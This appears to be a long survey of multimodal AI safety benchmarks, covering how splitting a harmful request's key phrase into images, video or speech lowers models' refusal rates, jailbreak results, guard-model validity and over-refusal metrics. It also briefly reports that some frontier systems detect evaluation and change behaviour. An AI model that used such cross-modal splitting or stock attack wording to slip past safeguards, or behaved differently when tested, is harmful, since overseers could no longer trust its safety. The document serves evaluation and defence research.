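A model has cross-modal consistency if it judges the same content the same way in every modality. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests this by presenting 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench in 24 formats each, for a total of 23,328 items.

Four of the formats put the whole request into one modality: typed text, an image of the text, a video of the text, or speech. The other 20 keep a typed instruction but move its harmful key phrase into another modality, so the instruction is, for example, to give steps for doing what "the image shows". Eight of these put the phrase in an image, a video or a recording, and 12 put it in both a recording and an image or video. The visual versions use a generated picture, written words or both, and some recordings have added noise.

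A model that misunderstands a request may give a harmless but irrelevant answer, which would look like safety. Pan and colleagues therefore had another model, Qwen-Plus, judge whether each answer showed understanding, contained harm or was a refusal. They score only the requests that the model understood. If $A$ is the share of these with a harmful answer and $R$ the share with a refusal, the safety score is

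$$S = \frac{(1 - A)(1 + 0.5R)}{1.5}.$$

The paper's printed formula for $A$ counts safe answers by mistake, but Pan and colleagues define $A$ correctly on the project page. A model that never gives a harmful answer and never refuses scores 0.67, so a lower score doesn't always mean more harm. When a generated picture replaced the key phrase, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.83 to 0.71. Its harmful answers rose only from 4.2% to 5.4%, while its refusals dropped from 59% to 26%.

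The consistency score is $e^{-5\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a model's safety scores across the formats. A score of 1 means that the model is equally safe, on average, in every format. The table shows six of the formats. Where the phrase is in an image, it is written out.

| Model | Typed | All in image | All in speech | Phrase in image | Phrase in speech | Phrase in both | Consistency |
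|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Unified-IO2-xxlarge | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
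| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Moving the whole request into an image or speech made little difference to most models, and often made them slightly safer. Safety fell much more when only the key phrase was moved. MiniCPM-o gave harmful answers to 15.6% of typed requests, 17.1% of requests written in an image and 15.1% of spoken ones. The rate was 62.3% when only the phrase was in the image, and 78.6%, the worst result in the benchmark, when the image combined a generated picture with the written phrase. Pan and colleagues emphasise that six of the ten models are weakest when sound and vision both carry the phrase. Judging by the table,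 though, taking the phrase out of the instruction appears to matter more than the number of modalities.

A model can be consistent without being safe. Unified-IO2 has the second-best consistency score because it is unsafe almost everywhere. The score also compares averages rather than individual requests, so a model could score 1 if it refused one half of the requests when typed and only the other half when spoken, even though it never treated the same request alike.

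Other tests of spoken requests give conflicting results. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), refusal carried over from text to speech with little loss, and Gemini 3 Pro refused spoken requests more often (92.1%) than written English ones (82.5%). In RedVox, speech was the most vulnerable format, with harmful answers to between 10% and 44% of requests. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Phi4 was slightly more toxic in response to speech, and Qwen2 was slightly more toxic in response to text. These studies used different models and requests, and together they don't support a general rule that speech is less safe.

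### Failing to understand, or failing to behave safely

A benchmark without harmful content can measure how well models understand each modality. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 10,220 multiple-choice questions for *XModBench* and made six versions of each, with the question in one modality and the four options in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right text option for 88.6% of visual questions but only 71.0% of questions in sound. On the same two tasks, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 76.3% and 62.0%, and people scored 95.6% and 92.4%.

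The paper also reports a "disparity" of 49 points between text and audio for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is the sum of two gaps, of about 21 and 28 points, so the average loss from replacing text with sound is about 24 points.

In Omni-SafetyBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B are about as safe with spoken requests as with written ones, which suggests that weak understanding of audio does not lead directly to unsafe behaviour. The comparison with XModBench is loose, because XModBench includes music, traffic and the position of sounds, which are harder for these models than clear synthetic speech. Its audio results are probably more relevant to dangers that a model has to recognise from background noise.

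The answers themselves provide better evidence. When an Omni-SafetyBench request has its key phrase in the image, a model can't give detailed harmful instructions on the subject unless it has read or recognised the phrase, so those answers are safety failures. In VLSBench, a model can answer the question without looking at the picture, so a harmful answer may mean only that it missed the danger.

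*Transfer Safety Awareness* sorts 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, half from VLSBench and half from SIUO, by whether the model mentioned the dangerous element. In 37% of the answers, it did not. In the other 63%, it responded to the element but did not treat it as a risk. In one case, it correctly identified a firearm and then explained how to swap the gun's parts efficiently. The model may have noticed some dangers without mentioning them, so 37% is an upper estimate of how often it failed to see the danger in these answers.

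Scoring only the requests a model understood does not completely separate its safety from its ability to understand the input. The judge in Omni-SafetyBench counts a safety refusal as a sign of understanding, so a model may get credit for refusing a request it did not understand. The requests that a model understands can also differ between formats. In the extreme case, the six open models understood fewer than 20% of the video-only requests and have no score for that format.

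### An experiment to separate the explanations

When Omni-SafetyBench moves the key phrase of a request into another modality, it also splits the request. A better experiment would use the same requests and make only one of these changes at a time.

| Change to a typed harmful request | What a drop in safety would suggest |
|---|---|
| Put the key phrase in a separate typed note | Models struggle with divided requests, even in text |
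| Add a blank image or a silent recording | The presence of another modality weakens refusal |
| Replace explicit wording with an innocuous equivalent | Refusal depends on harmful words |
| Move the separate note into an image or recording | The modality itself matters, beyond the division |

Each request would need a harmless counterpart, to detect models that simply refuse more often. It would also need a plain question about the content, such as "what does the note mention?", to check that the model understood it without relying on its answer to the harmful request. RedVox has in effect tested the second row for sound, and found a drop. The first row would be the most informative addition, because if a typed note weakened safety as much as an image did, better training on divided text might fix much of the problem without any new images.

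### Training on more than text

Pan and colleagues also trained MiniCPM-o-2.6 on different kinds of safety data. Text-only training raised its score from 0.75 to 0.87 on typed requests, and from 0.29 to 0.47 when the key phrase was in an image. Training on VLGuard, a dataset of images and text, also raised the score to 0.87 on typed requests, but to 0.78 with the phrase in an image. Although VLGuard contains no sound, it also helped more than text-only training when the phrase was in speech (0.74 against 0.62). The model may have learned to look for harm outside the typed instruction, since a match between modalities can't explain that gain.

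They then converted a text-only dataset and VLGuard into four formats each, keeping the content the same. Models trained in the same format as the test did only slightly better than models trained on the original data. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that every modality needs its own safety training, though it comes from one model.

In a further, less encouraging experiment, the researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Omni models on typed versions of the benchmark's own 972 requests. Safety improved most on typed text, but it improved by only about 2 points when sound and vision carried the key phrase. The training was light, so the gains might have carried over further with a longer run.

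Some developers now include several modalities in safety training from the start. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, in stages that alternate between text, images and mixed inputs. It lists text, image and video as the modalities for safety, but not audio. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) describes safety training for two Qwen models on 6,583 multi-modal examples, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

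Balaji and colleagues try to make unlearning with data from one modality carry over better to another. Their method finds the parts of a model that most affect this carry-over and concentrates unlearning there. In LLaVA-1.5, it cut the success rate of harmful text requests after image-only unlearning from 13.9% to 1.4%. The method needs a small set of examples from the other modality to find those parts, but it does not train on those examples.

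## Why no benchmark covers all combinations of inputs

Multi-modal safety has many benchmarks, but none is standard. VLSU, MCBench and Omni-SafetyBench each test only some combinations of inputs. Each uses its own harm categories and scoring, so nobody can compare a model's result on one benchmark with another model's result on a different one.

To become a standard, a benchmark needs good questions, and other researchers have to accept its harm categories and scoring. Some test items must stay hidden from developers, someone has to replace items that have become too easy, and developers who did not build the benchmark have to report results on it.

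The closest thing to a standard for text is AILuminate, from the non-profit industry consortium MLCommons. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes AILuminate as having 12 hazard categories and more than 24,000 prompts per language. MLCommons publishes some of the prompts for practice, keeps the rest for the official test, and grades the answers with a group of judge models.

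Multi-modal benchmarks share much less. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean test of text and images, reuses MM-SafetyBench, but it had to map the older test's 13 categories onto its own and add newly written data for the missing ones. VLSU has 15 categories. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) presents a benchmark with its own judge, built on Qwen3-VL-8B.

### The arithmetic of coverage

A request to a system that accepts text, image, audio and video can use any non-empty set of these four modalities, which gives $2^4 - 1 = 15$ possible sets. Four contain a single modality, and the other 11 are combinations: six pairs, four triples and one set of all four.

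Omni-SafetyBench covers five of the 11 combinations, because its mixed formats always include a typed instruction and never combine an image with a video. One of the six it omits is a spoken question about a photo with nothing typed, which is an ordinary way to use a phone.

A thorough test would also vary which inputs are risky on their own. In a set of $k$ modalities, each input can be safe or risky, which gives $2^k$ patterns. Over the 11 combinations, the total is

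$$\binom{4}{2}2^2 + \binom{4}{3}2^3 + \binom{4}{4}2^4 = 24 + 32 + 16 = 72.$$

Harm categories, languages, conversation length and attack types then multiply this number. The table works out a coarse grid and a fine one.

| | Coarse grid | Fine grid |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of modalities | 11 | 72 |
| Harm categories | 12 | 61 |
| Languages | 3 | 3 |
| One question, or a longer conversation | 2 | 2 |
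| Plain request, or one of 12 attack types | 13 | 13 |
| Cells | 10,296 | 342,576 |
| Items per cell | 24 | 60 |
| Items in total | 247,104 | 20,554,560 |

Most of these values come from existing tests. The coarse grid uses AILuminate's 12 categories and three languages, along with the 12 attack types and 24 prompts per hazard from Maple and colleagues' text-only test. The fine grid takes its 61 categories and 60 items per cell from *USB* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for text and images. Neither grid includes the harmless requests needed to test for over-refusal, which would roughly double each total.

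Even 60 items per cell give only a rough estimate of a model's failure rate. If the model handles all 60 safely, its true failure rate in that cell could still be about 5%. With 24 items, all handled safely, it could be about 12%.

Human grading is not feasible at this scale. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tested four models on 363 prompts in two languages, with and without images, and collected 52,272 harm ratings, or nine per response. At that rate, the coarse grid would need more than 2.2 million ratings for each model, so any benchmark near full coverage has to rely on automated judges.

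Arguably, a benchmark doesn't need to cover every cell. Some are far-fetched, such as patent infringement that emerges only from the combination of a silent video and a soundtrack. Software testers often cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. On the fine grid, that could take as few as 4,392 cells, the number of modality patterns times the number of harm categories. Choosing test items more carefully could also help. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* is a method for auditing benchmarks question by question, partly so that researchers can build smaller ones.

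A smaller test may miss failures that occur only when three or more conditions combine. *Same Model, Different Weakness* found that a model's vulnerability depends on language and modality together. A test that covers every pair of conditions would include those cases, but it might miss a failure that occurs only with a particular language, a particular attack and a spoken request.

Existing benchmarks mostly vary one dimension at a time. Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) observe that benchmarks are typically either multilingual but text-only, or multi-modal but in a single language.

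### USB: a grid for text and images

USB is the most systematic attempt to fill such a grid, but it covers only text and images. It crosses 61 harm categories with four pairings: both inputs risky, only the text risky, only the image risky, and neither risky. This gives 244 cells, one eighteenth of the 4,392 needed for four modalities.

In the first version of the paper, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) merged 13 public benchmarks, removed poor items and counted the grid cells that still had more than 20 items. The merged set filled 59.8% of the grid. JailbreakV filled the most of any single benchmark, at 30.7%, while MM-SafetyBench filled 10.7% and VLSBench 7.8%.

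To fill the gaps, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro propose risky scenarios. An image generator made the pictures, and an auxiliary model wrote questions to go with them. The researchers kept a request only if at least one of ten models gave a harmful answer. Two specialists checked the labels, and a third settled disagreements. The main set has about 14,000 items and fills 98.3% of the grid. A smaller "hard" set contains the requests from each cell that most often led to harmful answers.

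The 2025 version tested 17 models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows six of them. The middle four columns give the percentage of requests that led to a harmful answer in public safety, the largest of the benchmark's three domains. The last column gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Model | Both risky | Only text risky | Only image risky | Neither risky | Harmless requests refused |
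|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.6 | 3.0 | 20.5 | 32.0 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.3 | 24.1 | 49.5 | 65.6 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 12.5 | 52.7 | 74.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.8 | 22.0 | 64.7 | 76.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25.5 | 26.8 | 67.9 | 80.7 | 1.4 |
| VILA-7B | 89.1 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 90.2 | 32.5 |

The models do best when the text is risky and worst when neither input is risky, except for VILA-7B, which fails almost everywhere. GPT-4o does about equally well on risky text whether or not the image is risky. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal depends heavily on explicit wording.

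The figures for "neither risky" also depend on what the judge counts as harm. One example from that pairing is the question "How can I reproduce this sticker?", which USB lists under violations of business ethics. It could be a request to forge an inspection seal or a question about crafts, depending on the sticker. A strict judge will report more failures on such prompts than a lenient one, and there is no agreed standard for deciding which judge is right.

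Zheng and colleagues conclude that models struggle to avoid harmful answers and needless refusals at the same time. Among the five commercial models in the 2025 version, the fewer harmful answers a model gives, the more harmless requests it refuses. The open models don't follow this pattern. VILA-7B gives harmful answers and refuses harmless requests more often than any of the other 16 models, so part of the problem is a failure to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than a trade-off between caution and helpfulness.

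The refusal figures rest on much less data. All the harmless requests came from MOSSBench, the only existing set the researchers could find, which has about 300 items. That is little more than one item for each of the 244 cells, too few to show where a model is overcautious.

The 2026 version extends the test to 22 models and again finds them weakest when the risk is only in the image or only in the combination.

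### Seven models under one protocol

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran existing benchmarks on seven models under shared rules in January 2026, rather than building a new grid. Two of the models, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, generate images. The other five received text and images in seven tests, with no extra safety instructions. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, and its last three columns show the tests with jailbreaks.

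| Model | MemeSafetyBench | MIS (several images) | USB, hard set | SIUO | VLJailbreakBench | JailbreakV | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.7 | 74.5 | 79.9 | 98.2 | 60.6 | 86.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 95.1 | 61.6 | 74.3 | 90.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.4 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 87.4 | 45.7 | 76.0 | 85.3 |
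| Doubao 1.8 | 60.5 | 67.1 | 66.0 | 94.6 | 41.7 | 55.6 | 78.8 |

All the models answered the same items and had the same judge, so their scores can be compared. GPT-5.2 leads on six of the seven tests, including VLJailbreakBench, where it leads by 37 points.

The SIUO scores are harder to believe. SIUO tests interaction-only harm, which models struggle with on other benchmarks, yet all five models score higher on it than on the other three ordinary tests. Ma and colleagues infer that models handle such cases comparatively well. But their judge, Qwen3Guard, is a guard model for text. A cheerful reply about how wonderful falling must feel looks harmless without the image of the rooftop, so the high scores may partly reflect harm that the judge missed.

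For their jailbreak tests, Ma and colleagues used attacks that other researchers had published, and did not adapt them to each model. They argue that GPT-5.2's scores make it reasonable to expect strong safety against adaptive attacks too. But their own text experiments suggest otherwise. Safety rates fell below 6% under the worst attacks, and one successful method against GPT-5.2 adjusted its questions from turn to turn.

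This evaluation also shows that a benchmark can miss a serious failure by leaving out one combination of inputs. Under one text attack, Grok 4.1 Fast responded safely 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese. The multilingual part of the study covered 18 languages, but only in text. None of the seven models was tested with sound or video.

Its reuse of USB's hard set should have allowed a comparison over time. Under GPT-4o as judge, ten older models gave harmful answers to 73% of the hard set on average. Under Qwen3Guard, the five newer models gave unsafe answers to between 7% and 36%. Newer models are probably safer, but because the judge changed along with the models, nobody can say how much of the drop is real. (One researcher worked on both papers, so this is only partly a case of outsiders adopting a benchmark.)

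### What developers report

Developers' reports tend to sort safety tests by hazard rather than by kind of input. The frontier safety summary in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the practices of eight developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also groups evaluations by hazard.

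This is a sensible order for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. But readers can't learn from a hazard-level result whether the model behaves differently when the request arrives with a photo, unless the developer breaks the result down by type of input. Both documents date from 2025, so developers may report something different for current models.

Comparisons by outsiders have mostly used text. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives scores on five text tests for models from six developers. On four of the tests, every model scored between 0.92 and 1.00, so those tests now barely distinguish the models. Scores on the fifth, HarmBench, ranged from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. Two other developers, Z.ai and Alibaba, had no scores.

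### MLCommons and the international reports

MLCommons has gone furthest towards a shared test, but its tests use few images. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists 59,624 prompts and 477 images across the AILuminate family. The ordinary safety test is text-only, in English, French and Chinese. Images appear only in the jailbreak test, in English, and neither test covers sound or video.

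MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes an early version of the jailbreak test, which covered 39 text systems and five that take text and images. Attacks lowered the average safety score by 19.8 points for the text systems and 25.3 points for those that also take images. This difference is weak evidence that images make attacks more effective, because the second group had only five systems and each group had a different set of baseline questions.

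That announcement promised that version 1.0, planned for early 2026, would support more modalities. The version that Maple and colleagues published in October 2026 dropped images instead. It tests eight open-weight models with single text prompts and explicitly leaves multi-modal inputs to future releases.

Maple and colleagues put much of their work into measurement. They calibrated their automated judges against human ratings and found that the judges tended to label safe responses unsafe. Attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The researchers can't yet say whether those models are robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or were scored incorrectly. These uncertainties arose with only one modality and one turn, so a standard for 11 combinations is some way off.

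A separate MLCommons project covers images. *The Performance and Representation Gap* (March 2026) described more than 7,000 pairs of text and images from four places in Asia, with a first release planned for the summer. *Pluralis v0.1* (July 2026), a multicultural and multilingual benchmark, appears to be that release.

People from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in the MLCommons working group, which is a first step towards adoption. But MLCommons removed the names of the systems it tested from the results page for its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, so a hospital can't use those results to choose between two assistants.

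The international reports ask for better evaluation in general terms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and governments, calls AI auditing "developing but still immature" and says that new benchmarks are regularly "introduced, improved on, gamed, and saturated". Its priorities include safety benchmarks across many languages, but have no matching item for modalities. It also asks that evaluation reports document the system version, task, success criteria and test conditions, and a developer could easily add the kinds of input to that list.

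The Consensus also points out that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on how badly a system could behave. A multi-modal system could behave worse on any untested combination of inputs.

Models may also recognise tests. The Consensus cites Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for evidence that some frontier systems can tell when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour.

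### New papers, old models

Safety papers often test models that their developers have already replaced. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, from April 2026, used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 as its closed models. VLSU appeared at a 2026 conference, but its figures on the trade-off between blocking too much and too little come from Gemini 1.5. USB's collection of public datasets ended in December 2024, and the paper appeared at a conference in July 2026.

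The age of the models tested can change the conclusion. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (June 2026), a test of AI agents, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more than 70% of the time, but the rate was substantially lower for the newer Gemini 3 Flash. The older result alone would make Google's newer model seem more vulnerable than it is. Progress was less clear for DeepSeek, whose V4-Pro improved on V3.2 but stayed in the middle range, so old results can't all be adjusted by a fixed amount.

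Some delay is unavoidable because human labelling and peer review take months, but the faster pace of capability testing suggests that much of it is avoidable. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark*, published on November 10, 2026, already includes the newly released Claude Fable 5.2, which led with 57%. The benchmark has 200 private tasks that require material such as engineering drawings and medical scans, and an AI judge grades the work. Google DeepMind created it, and an outside firm ran it on both Google's and competitors' models. Safety benchmarks could use the same arrangement. Safety researchers can also work with current models, as Barrios and Barrios did in November 2026 when they tested Claude Opus 5.5 on MSSBench.

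### Is one standard desirable?

The argument for a standard benchmark is that it would make results comparable. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's rate of harmful answers typically varied by more than 40 points between benchmarks, and sometimes by as much as 80. With that much variation, a developer can find a test on which almost any model scores well. MLCommons also argues that a shared test gives companies records that auditors can check, for instance under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.

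The usual objection is that developers will train their models to do well on the test. The results of Ma and colleagues are compatible with this. Four of the five models they tested did best on the oldest of three jailbreak sets, from 2023, and worst on the newest, from 2025. But the newest set was a subset chosen for difficulty, which could also explain the pattern.

Maple and colleagues note that a developer who trains to the test could also teach a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. This would raise the model's safety score but make the model less useful.

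Keeping test items hidden reduces this problem but limits outside scrutiny. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and lets only authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence. USB's items are public, so anyone can spot the ambiguous sticker question or train a model on it.

Another objection is that a standard can discourage testing of whatever it leaves out. If buyers and regulators treat a good AILuminate grade as proof of safety, developers have little reason to test spoken questions about photos, which no part of AILuminate covers. This seems the more serious objection for multi-modal systems because the gaps in coverage are so large. It would partly help to publish every grade with the full grid of input combinations and leave the untested cells blank.

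Harm categories may not be fully shareable across regions either. MLCommons gives the example of a user who asks whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. An encouraging answer is fine in many places, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for seeing someone off at a funeral, so MLCommons has regional partners define acceptable answers within a common framework. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes adapting the 12 hazard categories to each region instead of only translating them.

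These objections apply mainly to a single fixed set of questions. They apply less to a shared judge, a published mapping between harm categories, and a rule that researchers report the combinations and model versions tested for every result. With those in place, Ma and colleagues could have compared their USB results with the older ones, even though both covered only a small share of the possible combinations.

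## What a safety score shows and what it can hide

A safety score is valid if it rises only when the property it names rises. A guard model's recall, for example, should show how well the guard recognises harm. But recall also rises when the guard simply flags more content of every kind, harmful or not, and that increase is not evidence of better recognition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines validity more generally as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure.

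*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same property should give similar scores (convergent validity), and a test's scores should not simply reflect a different property (discriminant validity). Benchmark designers often skip such checks. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review left out benchmarks that need sound or video.

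*Omni-UBench*, from October 2026, is unusual because Wang and colleagues built checks of this kind into it. It contains 183,977 samples from 37 existing datasets, and more than half are jailbreaks. They tested seven general models acting as guards and eight dedicated guards. The general models include Gemini-2.5-Flash and MiMo-V2.5, but none of the current leading models. Each system receives three scores out of 100. Safety measures how well it detects unsafe requests, and utility measures how often it passes ordinary harmless ones. Reliability measures how often it passes harmless inputs designed to expose bad reasons for a verdict, such as blank images or wording borrowed from attacks.

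### Flagging everything

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the smallest general model in the test, scored 80.3 for safety, well above the 67.1 of the dedicated guard OmniGuard-7B. Its utility score was only 34.5, and its reliability score about 12.2. Wang and colleagues combine the three with a geometric mean:

$$(80.3 \times 34.5 \times 12.2)^{1/3} \approx 32.3$$

An ordinary average would give 42.3. A single very low score lowers the geometric mean more, and a guard that flagged every input would score zero overall because its utility would be zero.

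A model can get a high safety score without distinguishing attacks from harmless questions. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged 93% of the attacks in MM-SafetyBench, but also 93% of ordinary questions about harmless pictures. On VLSBench, where the typed question doesn't reveal the harm, it flagged 87%, less than its rate for the harmless questions.

A combined score can also hide a weakness. OmniGuard-7B came third overall with 86.0, although it caught only 35% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks, because its utility and reliability scores were near-perfect. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Omni-30B had almost the same overall score with the opposite strengths, so an operator who mainly fears missed attacks can't tell from the leaderboard which of the two to choose.

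Accuracy can be just as misleading for a guard that flags nothing. In the experiments reported in *OmniGuard*, Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled every image in three test sets safe and was still right 64.2% of the time, because most of the images were safe. Its F1 was zero. (Its developers designed it for conversations about images, so the result is a better argument against accuracy than against the guard.)

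Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, separate a model's general readiness to refuse from its ability to tell requests apart. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right).$$

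A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means the model refuses more, averaged over the two groups. If a model refuses 93% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, $d'$ is zero.

The researchers attached a plain white image to written requests that never mention an image. Qwen3-VL-2B then refused 96.8% of harmful requests, up from 90.1%, which would count as an improvement on a test containing only harmful requests. But it also refused 74.1% of harmless requests, up from 40.0%, and $d'$ fell from about 1.54 to 1.21. The white image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven looser, while $d'$ clearly improved in only three. So an empty second input doesn't always weaken refusal, although silence and noise tended to do so for the open models in RedVox.

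Measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also raises a validity problem because someone has to decide what counts as a refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses an existing detector that searches answers for phrases from a fixed list. The list includes "I cannot", but also "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can appear in a helpful answer. The study therefore treats its over-refusal rates as upper bounds.

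### Reacting to the wording

Many multi-modal jailbreaks use stock phrases, such as a request for detailed steps to perform the activity named in the picture. MultiGuard and other guards often flag such wording even when the picture is harmless. When Wang and colleagues paired harmless pictures, recordings and videos with phrases from known attacks, the guards wrongly flagged an average of 46% of the pictures, 29% of the recordings and 39% of the videos.

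The table shows the share of inputs that each of five guards flagged. The last two columns are for harmless pictures from the same source, first with ordinary questions and then with the borrowed phrases.

| Guard | MM-SafetyBench attacks | Harmless, ordinary question | Harmless, attack-like wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, fine-tuned | 100% | 0% | 83% |
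| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 70% | 1% | 25% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 35% | 3% | 3% |

The fine-tuned Phi-4 matches MultiGuard's perfect scores in the first two number columns, but the last column suggests that, like MultiGuard, it mostly detects the wording. Gemini-2.5-Flash catches fewer attacks but is much better at telling an attack from a harmless picture with similar wording.

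Across the benchmark, guards that catch more of the MM-SafetyBench attacks also tend to flag more of the harmless pictures with attack-like wording. The correlation across all 15 systems is 0.51. It rises to 0.90 without the original Phi-4-Multimodal, which flags most of the harmless pictures and catches few attacks. High recall on MM-SafetyBench is therefore weak evidence that a guard understands images.

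These false alarms don't show how often a guard would wrongly flag real users' requests, because few people send a holiday photo with no text on it and ask for steps to perform the activity written at the bottom. The test shows what a guard reacts to, but the utility score is a better guide to ordinary use.

### Judging without using the input

When Wang and colleagues blanked out unsafe requests, the guards still flagged an average of 26% of the images and 23% of the recordings. A few guards produced most of these flags, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and MiMo-V2.5 produced none.

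A guard that ignores the picture will still pass the test if it usually answers "safe". MiniCPM-o-4.5 flagged only 8% of the blanked images, but it caught only 23% of the unsafe pairs in VLSBench.

GuardReasoner-Omni-7B seems to do much better, since it flagged nearly every VLSBench pair and none of the blanks. But it also flagged 21% of ordinary questions about harmless pictures and 74% of harmless pictures with attack-like wording. It evidently responds to the picture, but it may be responding partly to the presence of any content at all.

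Models can also do well on tests of visual understanding without seeing any images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and gave the questions to four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multi-modal models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

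The 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-choice questions with images and 60% without them. It keeps three quarters of its accuracy without images, but random guessing would score 25%, so it keeps only 64% of its advantage over guessing. The X-ray result is harder to explain by lucky guesses, because random guessing would not beat radiologists.

Hu and colleagues showed that safety tests have a similar weakness when the typed question reveals the harm. Running every item with and without its image is an easy check. It works better for a whole benchmark than for a single answer, since a model may give the same answer both times but still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison as a proxy for whether the model used the image.

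### When more modalities make a test easier

One might expect guards to do worse as the number of input types grows. Wang and colleagues found no such pattern.

| Input | Average recall |
|---|---|
| SIUO: a safe image and safe text that are harmful together | 39% |
| Silent video showing a written request | 42% |
| Text with video | 76% |
| Text, video and audio | 93% |

The three video rows come from Omni-SafetyBench, whose design explains most of the difference between them. When Pan and colleagues combine text, video and audio, the video and audio both contain the harmful phrase, so a guard that can't process the video can still detect the phrase in the audio. The 13 systems that accept video caught 90% of requests with text and audio alone, so adding the video made little difference. SIUO doesn't repeat harmful content across inputs, because its harm arises only from their combination.

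Difficulty therefore depends less on the number of modalities than on whether each input contains the whole danger or only part of it.

The silent-video result is striking because the same 13 systems caught 94% of written requests shown in still images. Pan and colleagues confirmed with text-recognition software that the words in the videos are legible, but the guards seem to have trouble reading them. This fits the earlier finding that six open models understood fewer than 20% of these requests. The 42% average overstates how well the guards detect the requests, because it includes Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and MultiGuard, which flag about half of blank videos. Without those two, the average is 31%.

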